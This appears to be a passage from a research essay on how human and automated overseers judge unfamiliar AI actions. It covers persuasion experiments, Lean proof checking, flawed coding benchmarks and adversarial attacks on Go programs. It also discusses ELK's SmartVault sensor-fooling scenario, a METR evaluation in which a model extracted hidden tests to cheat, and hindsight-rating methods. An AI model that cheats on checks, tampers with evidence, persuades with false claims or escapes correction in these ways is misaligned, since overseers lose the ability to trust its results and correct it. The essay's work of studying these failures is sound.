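The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to the debaters' typical speed and message length. Under those limits, they were only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when claims were false. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

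These people were giving opinions on political questions rather than acting as overseers, had no particular expertise, and earned nothing for catching a false claim. The AI systems' effect had also fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. This decline does little to protect oversight, because an overseer usually approves an action or gives a rating soon after hearing the argument for it.

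Overseers could impose the same limits on speed and length. But the limited systems were still as persuasive as coached debaters, and some good actions need a long explanation. Adhikari's team took months to understand the extra ring in its detector design, and nobody could have justified it in 50-word messages.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people whose job was to find the right answer. In their second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. For each question, they saw its answer and argument, then researched online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, and the freelancers 73 to 74 percent. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. This was also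 true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe. Someone who finds that three of GPT-4's supporting claims are true may trust its conclusion more, even though the mistake is in a fourth. Another 10 people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also got 73 percent right on average. The best two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group is too small to show that overseers should do their research before they see the system's answer, but the idea is easy to test.

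Half of the 106 also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, and in the first wave of the study those who had it did slightly worse. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions would have led a beginner in a useful direction.

Trusting GPT-4 wasn't foolish in this study, since anyone who always agreed with it would have scored 75 percent. But in the invented example, approving every proposal loses 120 points, even though 80 percent of them are good.

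### What explanations are still worth

Overseers could protect themselves by ignoring explanations and rejecting whatever they don't understand, but they would then reject every good action that needs explaining. In the invented example, they would lose the 12 points that a careful overseer would have gained. Improving overseers' judgment would gain more. If better explanations or better checking cut the share of harmful proposals accepted from 30 to 10 percent, the overseer would gain 52 points.

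There is also evidence that explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5. The conversations multiplied the odds they gave its original answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right, but only by about 2.2 when it was wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessing claims also followed an AI system's advice more often when it was correct. One of them wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

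In 72 of the conversations with GPT-3.5, people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, or questioned it in several ways and combined its answers. But Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. If that result holds up, training on approval weakens one of the clues people rely on most to spot errors.

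*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. High school graduates judged answers to Indian engineering entrance exam problems that most of them could not solve. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers, and 25 people saw each kind of explanation. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

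| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures are a little more favorable than that, since one-sided explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 5. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. Presenting arguments on both sides raised acceptance of correct answers by about 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 6. A summary of the model's reasoning also raised acceptance of correct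 answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but by less.

In the invented example, overseers with the acceptance rates in the table would lose about 57 points without an explanation, 56 with the one-sided argument and 40 with arguments on both sides, so rejecting everything would be better in all three cases. The comparison is rough, because people might judge differently if they knew that 80 percent of the proposals were good, but it shows how accurate overseers have to be when one bad action outweighs ten good ones.

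False explanations can also be worse than no explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified birds with help from an AI system. Deliberately wrong explanations made them less accurate, especially the non-experts. An overseer judging work beyond their own ability is in the same position as those non-experts.

AI overseers have a similar weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers. Plausible explanations lowered their rejection rate by about 11 percentage points for correct answers and by a similar amount for wrong ones. On average, the judges became more lenient without clearly getting better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. An equal rise of about this size in both approval rates is enough to wipe out the gain in the invented example. Gemini 3.1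 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna barely changed their standards, so developers can reduce the problem by choosing judges carefully.

Developers can also change what they reward. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by telling the prosecutors which methods were acceptable, training them on a few honest examples and penalising dishonest methods. Training the models only to recognise fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The penalties worked because an auditor could compare every claim with the list of evidence. Nobody has such a list for an argument that relies on new physics, like the one for Christiano's accelerator.

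Showing overseers the case against a proposal doesn't require a list of known facts. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half the participants read arguments for both possible answers before they talked to the model. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong, which fits Palod's results. The benefit is similar to that of a very short debate, and dishonest debaters have already found ways around longer debates. Neither study trained the system to win approval, so the opposing arguments may help less against a system trained to do so.

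## What checking the outcome can establish

Outcome verification means checking what an action achieved by rules, tests, proof or observation. Overseers who could do this wouldn't need to weigh arguments for and against the action. They wouldn't need to understand it either, just as a driver can tell that a repaired car starts without knowing what the mechanic did.

A good check reduces both kinds of error. In the invented example of 100 unfamiliar proposals, a careful overseer accepted 72 of the 80 good ones and 6 of the 20 harmful ones, and gained 12 points. If a check instead passes 95 percent of the good proposals and 5 percent of the harmful ones, the overseer accepts 76 good proposals and 1 harmful one, and gains 76 − 10 = 66 points. This works only if the overseer can run the check before a harmful proposal does damage.

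A check may not measure what the overseer wants to know. When a system scores well with a strategy nobody understands, Farquhar and colleagues say the strategy may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that was scored wrongly because the situation is so unusual. They don't assume that people can tell which is true, or even notice that they need to ask. How well a check can distinguish the two depends on the kind of work.

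### Games

Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 was very good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The rules determine who has won any finished game, however strange it looks. They consider winning only fairly well defined in the video game StarCraft, because people may assume a limit on how many actions a player can take per minute. A program that acted faster than any human can might win under the rules without finding a better strategy.

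Even in Go, a win doesn't show that any particular move was good. Reinforcement learning deals with this by averaging over a great many games. When a program wins, training can reinforce all its moves, including its mistakes, but mistakes are more common in lost games, so over time the program learns to avoid them. An overseer judging one move by the result of one game can't average in this way.

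The overseer can create one by having a strong program play on from the same position many times, with and without the move. In the earlier invented example, Black won 55 percent of games after a shoulder hit and 50 percent after an ordinary move. Over 800 games with each move, the overseer would expect Black to win 440 and 400 respectively. The difference of 40 is about twice what chance alone typically produces, so it is fairly good evidence that the shoulder hit is better. Detecting a smaller advantage takes far more games. For an advantage of 0.6 percentage points, about what professionals gained per familiar move after 2016, equally strong evidence would take roughly 56,000 games with each move.

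These games measure how good the move is when that program plays both sides. The program will underrate a good move if it can't find the right follow-up, and overrate a bad one if it can't find the refutation. The same limitation applies when modern programs rate Move 37 as good but some of AlphaGo's other odd moves as bad, as Filan notes they do. The programs rate moves much more accurately than people do, but their ratings are still estimates, unlike the final score.

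KataGo, one of the programs that rate Move 37 as a good move, turned out to have a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarded it for winning. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could beat it. It had learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur on the research team learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

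An earlier attack by the same team got KataGo to pass too soon. KataGo treated some of the attacker's stones as dead, as human players would, but the computer rules didn't remove them, so the attacker won when the game was scored. Critics called this a technicality. Go has several sets of scoring rules that nearly always agree, and the attacker had found positions in which they disagreed.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring attack.

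KataGo's earlier results were genuine, but they came from opponents who weren't searching for its weaknesses. A program that wins 1,000 games in a row probably loses fewer than 0.3 percent of games against opponents of the same kind. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker, who can steer every game towards the rare positions in which the program fails. Nothing suggests that the position after Move 37 contains the ring weakness, so KataGo's evaluation of the move is still good evidence. But an overseer who trusts a system because of its record needs to know whether that record includes attempts to make it fail.

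### Mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, and a computer can check it. In Lean, the author writes the claim and the proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and accepted assumptions. It doesn't check whether a step looks useful. The kernel would accept a proof that n⁴ + 4 is never prime for n greater than 1, even if the proof added and subtracted 4n² for no apparent reason or used the imaginary unit. An overseer who had never heard of imaginary numbers could run the check and rely on the result.

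The overseer still has to read the claim. Suppose a system can't prove the full statement about n⁴ + 4 and submits a proof for even values of n only. This proof is easy, because n⁴ + 4 is then an even number greater than 2, and Lean accepts it. An overseer who sees that Lean has accepted a proof "about n⁴ + 4" but doesn't read the formal statement will wrongly approve it as a proof of the full statement.

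Other mismatches are harder to see. In Lean, subtraction on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on gives 0 when the true answer is negative, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgot this could prove that two different numbers can have a difference of zero. Research problems often depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. The software company noze writes in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) that a certificate lets people trust the Lean kernel instead of the model, but that a person still has to read the formal statement.

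OpenAI's 2026 releases show the difference this kind of check makes. In February, the company shared attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, it published ten results with Lean proofs. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model produced the arguments, while the company helped formalize them and took responsibility for their correctness. Outsiders can repeat such checks. For example, plby's public repository *Erdos90* contains a Lean proof of another 2026 OpenAI result, a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

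On 6 October, OpenAI published far more mathematics than experts could quickly read. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, presented a broad range of results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, which would be about 156 of the 372. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent, so readers have to check how much of the original problem each theorem covers.

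| | With a complete Lean proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of results | 156 | 216 |
| What the check establishes | The formal statement is true | Nothing yet |
| What people still have to check | Whether the statement matches the problem | The statement and every step of the argument |

OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could have problems, and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI as saying that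 an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

Lean is good at catching sign errors. But these 17 manuscripts, about 2 percent of the total, don't give an error rate, because nobody had checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If 95 percent of the 216 results without complete Lean proofs were correct, about 11 would be wrong, and readers would have no simple way to tell which.

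Mathematicians have confirmed very little so far. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. No outside expert appears to have published a full confirmation of any result since. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, and he expects acceptance to take time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that an independent advisory group OpenAI consulted on the release stressed that its involvement did not validate the results.

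Some experts' first reactions suggest that, without a formal check, correct papers might be rejected. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. The same writer asked one of OpenAI's chatbots, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and its reply called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". If any of these papers are correct, these were false rejections. A complete Lean proof of the right statement would establish that a result is correct, however badly the paper was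 written.

People still review the proof of an important result after Lean has checked it. In September, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. The system found the proof in about 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, said the problem had "apparently" been solved and that people still had to examine the proof. Mediafax notes that the institute's rules deliberately make this a long process.

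The reliability of a check also matters more when a system makes many attempts. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Suppose 400 of 4,000 attempts succeed, and the check passes every correct proof and 1 percent of the 3,600 wrong ones. It then passes 436 proofs, of which 36, or about 8 percent, are wrong. If only 40 attempts succeed, nearly half of the accepted proofs are wrong, even though the check is just as accurate. This is one reason to want the full record of failures, and Sutherland argues that OpenAI should publish the problems its model couldn't solve. The number of failed attempts makes no difference when there is a complete Lean proof of the right statement.

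A theorem can also be true but of little use. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had chosen some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the question was worth asking, and it doesn't make the argument clear enough for people to build on. An overseer who rewarded every new theorem that passed Lean could end up with a system that produces enormous numbers of trivial theorems.

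### Software tests

Developers usually check software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expect. Unlike a proof, these tests cover only some of the cases. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take nearly 600 years. A wrong program can therefore pass every test it is given, like the one that always returned zero.

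Tests can also reject correct programs. Suppose a task asks for a program that reports an error when a file is missing. The original developer's version prints "File not found", and the test checks for those exact words. A program that prints "No such file" does what the task asked but fails the test. Someone who sees only the test result will think the program doesn't work.

OpenAI found many cases of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In each task, an AI system receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and changes the code to fix it. The attempt counts as a success if the changed code passes tests based on the project's own fix. The set is called "Verified" because people had already reviewed the tasks to remove unsuitable ones.

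In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from a coding benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these tasks, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The proportion in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit concentrated on tasks that models failed, and flawed tests are one cause of failure. But even if all the other tasks were sound, those 82 would make up 16 percent of the benchmark.

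These false rejections resemble the ones that people make. Although a test doesn't judge how a program looks, a test written around one solution can carry its author's assumptions, so a program that solves the problem in an unexpected way may be more likely to fail. A system trained on such tests gets a higher reward for guessing what the original developer did than for finding a better solution.

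The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce details that the task description never mentions, and so pass a test that a solution worked out independently would fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September 2026.

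The audit suggests that developers can find false rejections by having people examine the test, as well as the programs, when strong systems repeatedly fail it. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, its audit could reveal little about the opposite error, wrong programs that pass. To find those, developers would also have to examine accepted programs, with new tests or by reading the code.

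The system should have no part in writing the new tests. In the MONA programming experiment, only independent tests showed that ordinary reinforcement learning had produced the worse programs, so developers without them would have chosen the wrong system.

### Conditions for a decisive check

For a check to settle whether an unfamiliar action is good or harmful, it has to meet five conditions:

1. It measures what the overseer wants, including any harm that the overseer wants to avoid.
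2. The system that proposed the action can't influence the check or its result.
3. It covers the situations in which people will rely on the action.
4. People can run it without risking serious damage.
5. The result arrives in time to affect the decision.

The first condition is the hardest to verify, because the check can't show that it has the right target. Lean can't compare a formal statement with what a mathematician meant, and running a test won't show that it requires the wrong error message. People have to make those comparisons. Doing so can still be much easier than judging the action, since a theorem that takes hundreds of pages to prove may take only a few lines to state. But for a business strategy, people might need to list everything they want to avoid, and a strange strategy is likely to cause harms that nobody thought to list.

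The second condition applies to every part of the check that the system helps make. If a system writes both a proof and its formal statement, it can succeed by making the statement easier to prove, even though it can't change the Lean kernel. Suppose that, in the example of 100 proposals, a system learns to get half of its harmful proposals past the check instead of 5 percent. The overseer still accepts 76 good proposals but now accepts 10 harmful ones, and the gain of 66 points becomes a loss of 24. A system that can tamper with the measurement could do even more damage.

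How much a check needs to cover depends on what people plan to do with the action. A few test runs may be enough for a program that someone will use once on a known file. A program that faces attackers needs tests by people trying to break it, as the KataGo results show. A proof can cover every input, but only under its assumptions. For example, a proof that a program's output never reveals a password doesn't rule out an attacker who works out the password from how long the program takes to answer.

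The last two conditions are easy to meet in Go and mathematics. A bad move loses a game, and a failed proof wastes some computing time. Developers can often run a new program on a separate computer with invented data, although some faults appear only in real use.

The entanglement experiment that Krenn had been convinced was wrong came close to meeting all five, because physicists could check the design mathematically and then test it in a laboratory. Christiano's particle accelerator is much harder to check, because overseers would have to build it first and might still not notice if it did something else.

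## Outcomes that come too late, can be faked or cannot be undone

Go and formal mathematics meet the conditions for a decisive check unusually well, but much of the work people would like to give a superhuman system fails at least one of those conditions.

### Late results, missing harms and dangerous trials

Ngo gave an example of a late result when he discussed his objection to myopic training. A system sends an email, and nobody can tell yet whether sending it was a good idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning can withhold the reward until a reply shows how the email was received. This works if the reply comes the next day. But suppose the email opens a negotiation that lasts two years, and the developers train a new system every six months. They will have trained four more systems by the time they learn whether the email was a mistake.

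Developers who can't wait for the final outcome may reward an early sign of success, such as a friendly reply, but that sign may leave out what matters. A final result can also leave it out. In the ransomware case that Farquhar and colleagues describe, nobody tampers with the bank balance, but it rises by the same amount whether the money comes from customers or from victims. Developers can penalize extortion only if they have thought of it.

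Some trials are dangerous to run at all. Suppose overseers let a system try a strange plan for a week, intending to stop it if anything goes wrong. If the system copies itself to other computers in the first hour, the overseers may see exactly what happened but be unable to reverse it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that future systems might spread too widely for developers to correct them, or might actively resist correction.

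As a precaution, developers can restrict what a system can do during the trial. They might let a system that manages a data centre choose any settings within a safe range. The system can then take unfamiliar actions, because overseers judge only whether it stays within the range. But they have to know where the danger starts, and there must be few ways around the restriction. For example, a system that can't delete a file might still overwrite it with blanks.

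### Results that look right on every sensor

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and a great many moving parts, and an AI system controls them because no person could. The system works as follows:

1. A predictor takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out.
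2. People judge samples of predicted footage, and a model learns to predict their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good.

The overseers don't have to understand the actions. They will accept movements that no guard would have thought of, as long as the footage shows the diamond on its pedestal at the end. The design therefore avoids the false rejections that come from judging actions by how they look. But the overseers will also approve actions that swap the diamond for a fake, or that let a thief put a picture of it in front of the camera, because the footage looks just as good.

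Christiano and colleagues think it is worth installing more cameras and other sensors, but they don't want to rely on this remedy. It may stop working once systems can carry out sophisticated enough plans, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

Sensors can become less reliable even if they don't change. Suppose the search finds 99 plans that really protect the diamond and one that fools every sensor. If the system picks among them at random, the chance of a fake is 1 percent. Now suppose a more skilful thief can defeat 98 of the 99 real plans. The search then finds only one real plan and one fake, so the chance of a fake rises to 50 percent. Overseers should therefore be more suspicious of a perfect result when the task is harder.

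Christiano later considered hiding sensors from the system, but it might find them or infer their locations from the overseers' past behaviour. He also considered experiments after the event, such as breaking an egg in the vault to see whether the room behaves normally. In an extreme case, tiny machines that had replaced everything in the room could imitate the crack and produce a yolk. He claimed only that such failures are possible.

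To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must somehow take account of the picture in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a "reporter", which would use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People could train the reporter on simple cases in which they know the answer.

But two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the predictor has computed into terms that people use. The other predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but when a picture hides an empty pedestal, the first answers that the diamond is gone and the second that it is safe. If the training answers contain any human mistakes, training will favour the second reporter, because it copies them.

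Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues developed the SmartVault example, later proposed checking why the footage shows the diamond. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts by finding the normal reason that the diamond appears in footage nobody has tampered with. Overseers would then test whether the same reason explains the footage that a new plan produces. This would suit unfamiliar actions, since a bizarre plan could pass if the diamond appears on camera simply because it is there. The center presents this as an outline of a strategy, not a working method.

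### A test score that depends on the treatment of cheating

The SmartVault is imaginary, but AI systems already interfere with tests. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

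METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
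|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The first estimate is METR's usual one, which Transformer puts roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The last is more than 20 times as high and far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

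No way of scoring cheating is clearly right. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, succeeding honestly in 40, failing honestly in 40 and cheating in 20. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if testers leave out the cheating attempts. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underrate the model. Leaving out the cheating attempts helps only if the remaining tasks are typical. In METR's case, leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

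METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading systems and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. People therefore had to use evidence from outside the test to judge whether the result was plausible, which outcome verification was supposed to make unnecessary. The evaluation also wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

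An overseer who had seen only the passes would have greatly overrated the model. METR avoided this because it could see how the model got them, and the model cheated fairly openly. METR found the openness reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

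### Should overseers see the results before they give a rating?

MONA's overseers rate actions before they know the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for nearly the opposite. They think overseers often give bad ratings because they have to guess what will happen, and a system can influence the guess. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows overseers a simulated result before they give a rating.

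Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely says that one model has it. If the shopper rates the conversation straight away, the chatbot gets a high rating for the lie. If the shopper first learns that the television isn't 8K, the rating falls. Liang and colleagues express the difference through the expected value of U, the shopper's benefit:

- The immediate rating reflects E[U] according to what the shopper believes after the conversation.
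- The hindsight rating reflects E[U] according to a simulator that hasn't seen the conversation.

The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing the shopper's beliefs, but it has no way to change the simulator's beliefs. Liang and colleagues say this holds even if the same AI system acts as the simulator. The simulator may be wrong about televisions, but what the chatbot tells the shopper can't make the simulator's errors more favourable to the chatbot.

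In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants. Only the assistant could see the features of the three products, so the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer and chose one product or none. It also judged which of two conversations was better. In the hindsight version, it learned whether the product met the customer's requirement before judging. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

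Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise they divided the lowest price of a suitable product by the price paid. If a customer paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800, the score would be 0.8.

When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the real benefit fell below zero, so customers would have been better off buying nothing. Both rose when training used ratings made with hindsight. The researchers then had 200 people use one of the two kinds of assistant in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated it from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

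| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so people could barely tell which assistant was misleading them. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first ratings had no significant correlation with the real benefit. The study was artificial, since the assistants gave prepared answers and people chose from an imaginary shop. But the difference in real benefit was large, and it was measured from people's choices, not estimated by another model.

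Farquhar and colleagues reply that Liang's method deals with misleading answers, which are single-step reward hacks, but creates a risk of multi-step ones, as approval based on a frozen model's decisions did in the MONA loan experiment. Rating each step separately doesn't help. As Ngo pointed out, if overseers see the final state before they rate anything, and it wrongly impresses them, they will give a high rating to every action that led to it.

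The invented ratings below show what each side is worried about.

| Action | Rating before the result | Rating after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the shopper that no television has 8K | 3 | 4 |
| Say falsely that one has it | 5 | 1 |
| Alter the record that will show whether the television has 8K | 2 | 5 |

Hindsight corrects the rating of the lie, but it also moves tampering with the record from the lowest rating to the highest. Liang's chatbot couldn't tamper with the record, because it could only talk and the televisions' features were fixed before the conversation began. A system that works on a computer for a week may be able to change both the result and the evidence of it. Hindsight is therefore a good remedy for misleading advice about facts that the adviser can't change, but a much riskier one for long tasks.

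Farquhar and colleagues would rate actions in advance and rely on scalable oversight to catch misleading answers, but the experiments on debate and persuasion give mixed evidence that it can. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. For Christiano's particle accelerator, the simulator would need to model physics that the overseers don't know, and they would have no independent reason to trust its forecast.

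### Trusting a system with a good record

Overseers could compromise by judging most proposals in advance, but giving strange ones the benefit of the doubt when the system's earlier strange proposals turned out well. People treat a good surgeon or engineer similarly. This at first seems to avoid the problem with hindsight, because overseers don't have to see the result of the present action before judging it.

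Christiano doubted that choosing actions purely by approval avoids the risks of hindsight. In an online discussion about how to design rewards, he said that overseers sometimes expect an action to work because similar actions have worked before. He thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out. But once overseers use it, the risks of hindsight can return.

Another participant described how this could happen to someone protecting a computer network with an imperfect attack detector. The person tries various defences, one of which happens to make the detector miss real attacks. The person sees fewer alarms, concludes that the defence works, and uses it more. People can make this mistake without an AI system. If an AI system proposed the defences, training would reward it for proposing more of the same kind, and overseers would approve each one in advance.

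Christiano said earlier in the discussion that overseers who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work. The other participant replied that this can't always be true if overseers also rely on past success. The objection seems right, and it applies to most human expertise. A doctor may prescribe a drug that works for unknown reasons, and is usually right to do so. Relying on a record of past success is riskier with an AI system, because training selects for whatever produces a good record.

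A system's record is also weaker evidence about its large actions than about its small ones. Suppose overseers consider three hypotheses about a system equally likely, then watch it complete 500 small, reversible tasks without visible harm.

| Possible system | Chance at the start | Chance after 500 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable on tasks of every size | 33.3% | 49.8% |
| Fails visibly in 1 percent of tasks of any size | 33.3% | 0.3% |
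| Reliable on small tasks but harmful on large ones | 33.3% | 49.8% |

The second kind of system has less than a 1 percent chance of completing 500 tasks without a failure, so the record almost rules it out. The first and third kinds would both have produced the same record, so overseers can't use it to tell them apart, and another 5,000 small tasks wouldn't help. The two SmartVault reporters present the same problem, since they agree on every case that people can check.

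A system could be of the third kind without planning to betray anyone. Large actions may depend on effects that are negligible in small ones, as when a trading strategy works with $10,000 but moves the whole market with $10 billion. People may have quietly repaired small errors before they grew, so the record makes the system look more reliable than it is. Overseers will also count a small action that fooled them as a success. A system may also act differently when it recognises a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

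Overseers need a longer record before they allow large actions, even if large actions fail no more often than small ones. Suppose a good action gains 1 point and a bad one loses 10. The action is then worth taking on average if the chance of failure is below about 9 percent, and 32 successes in a row establish that with 95 percent confidence. If a bad action loses 1,000 points, the chance of failure has to be below about 0.1 percent, which takes about 3,000 successes in a row to establish. If it loses a million points, overseers need about 3 million, and few organisations will ever get that many comparable trials.

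Overseers can still use a system's track record by extending it gradually. A system that has managed budgets of $1,000 well might next manage $5,000, with overseers checking again what has changed. This works as long as every step can be reversed. It helps little with an accelerator, where the step that matters may be the one from a bench experiment to a finished machine.

### Using results to test the overseer

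Results are useful even if they never affect the system's reward. Developers can have overseers rate a set of proposals, then carry out a sample under safe conditions and compare the results with the ratings. This lets developers learn how good the overseers' judgment is while still training the system on approval given in advance.

The sample should include proposals that the overseers rejected. Ordinarily nobody carries those out, so nobody learns which were good. Suppose overseers reject 200 unfamiliar proposals, and developers try 50 of them, chosen at random, in an isolated copy of the workplace. If 15 turn out to be good, about 30 percent of all the rejections were probably false, give or take 13 percentage points. This test would measure false rejections directly, whereas the argument about lost superhuman solutions relies mostly on inference. Trying some approved proposals and counting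 the harmful ones would be just as useful.

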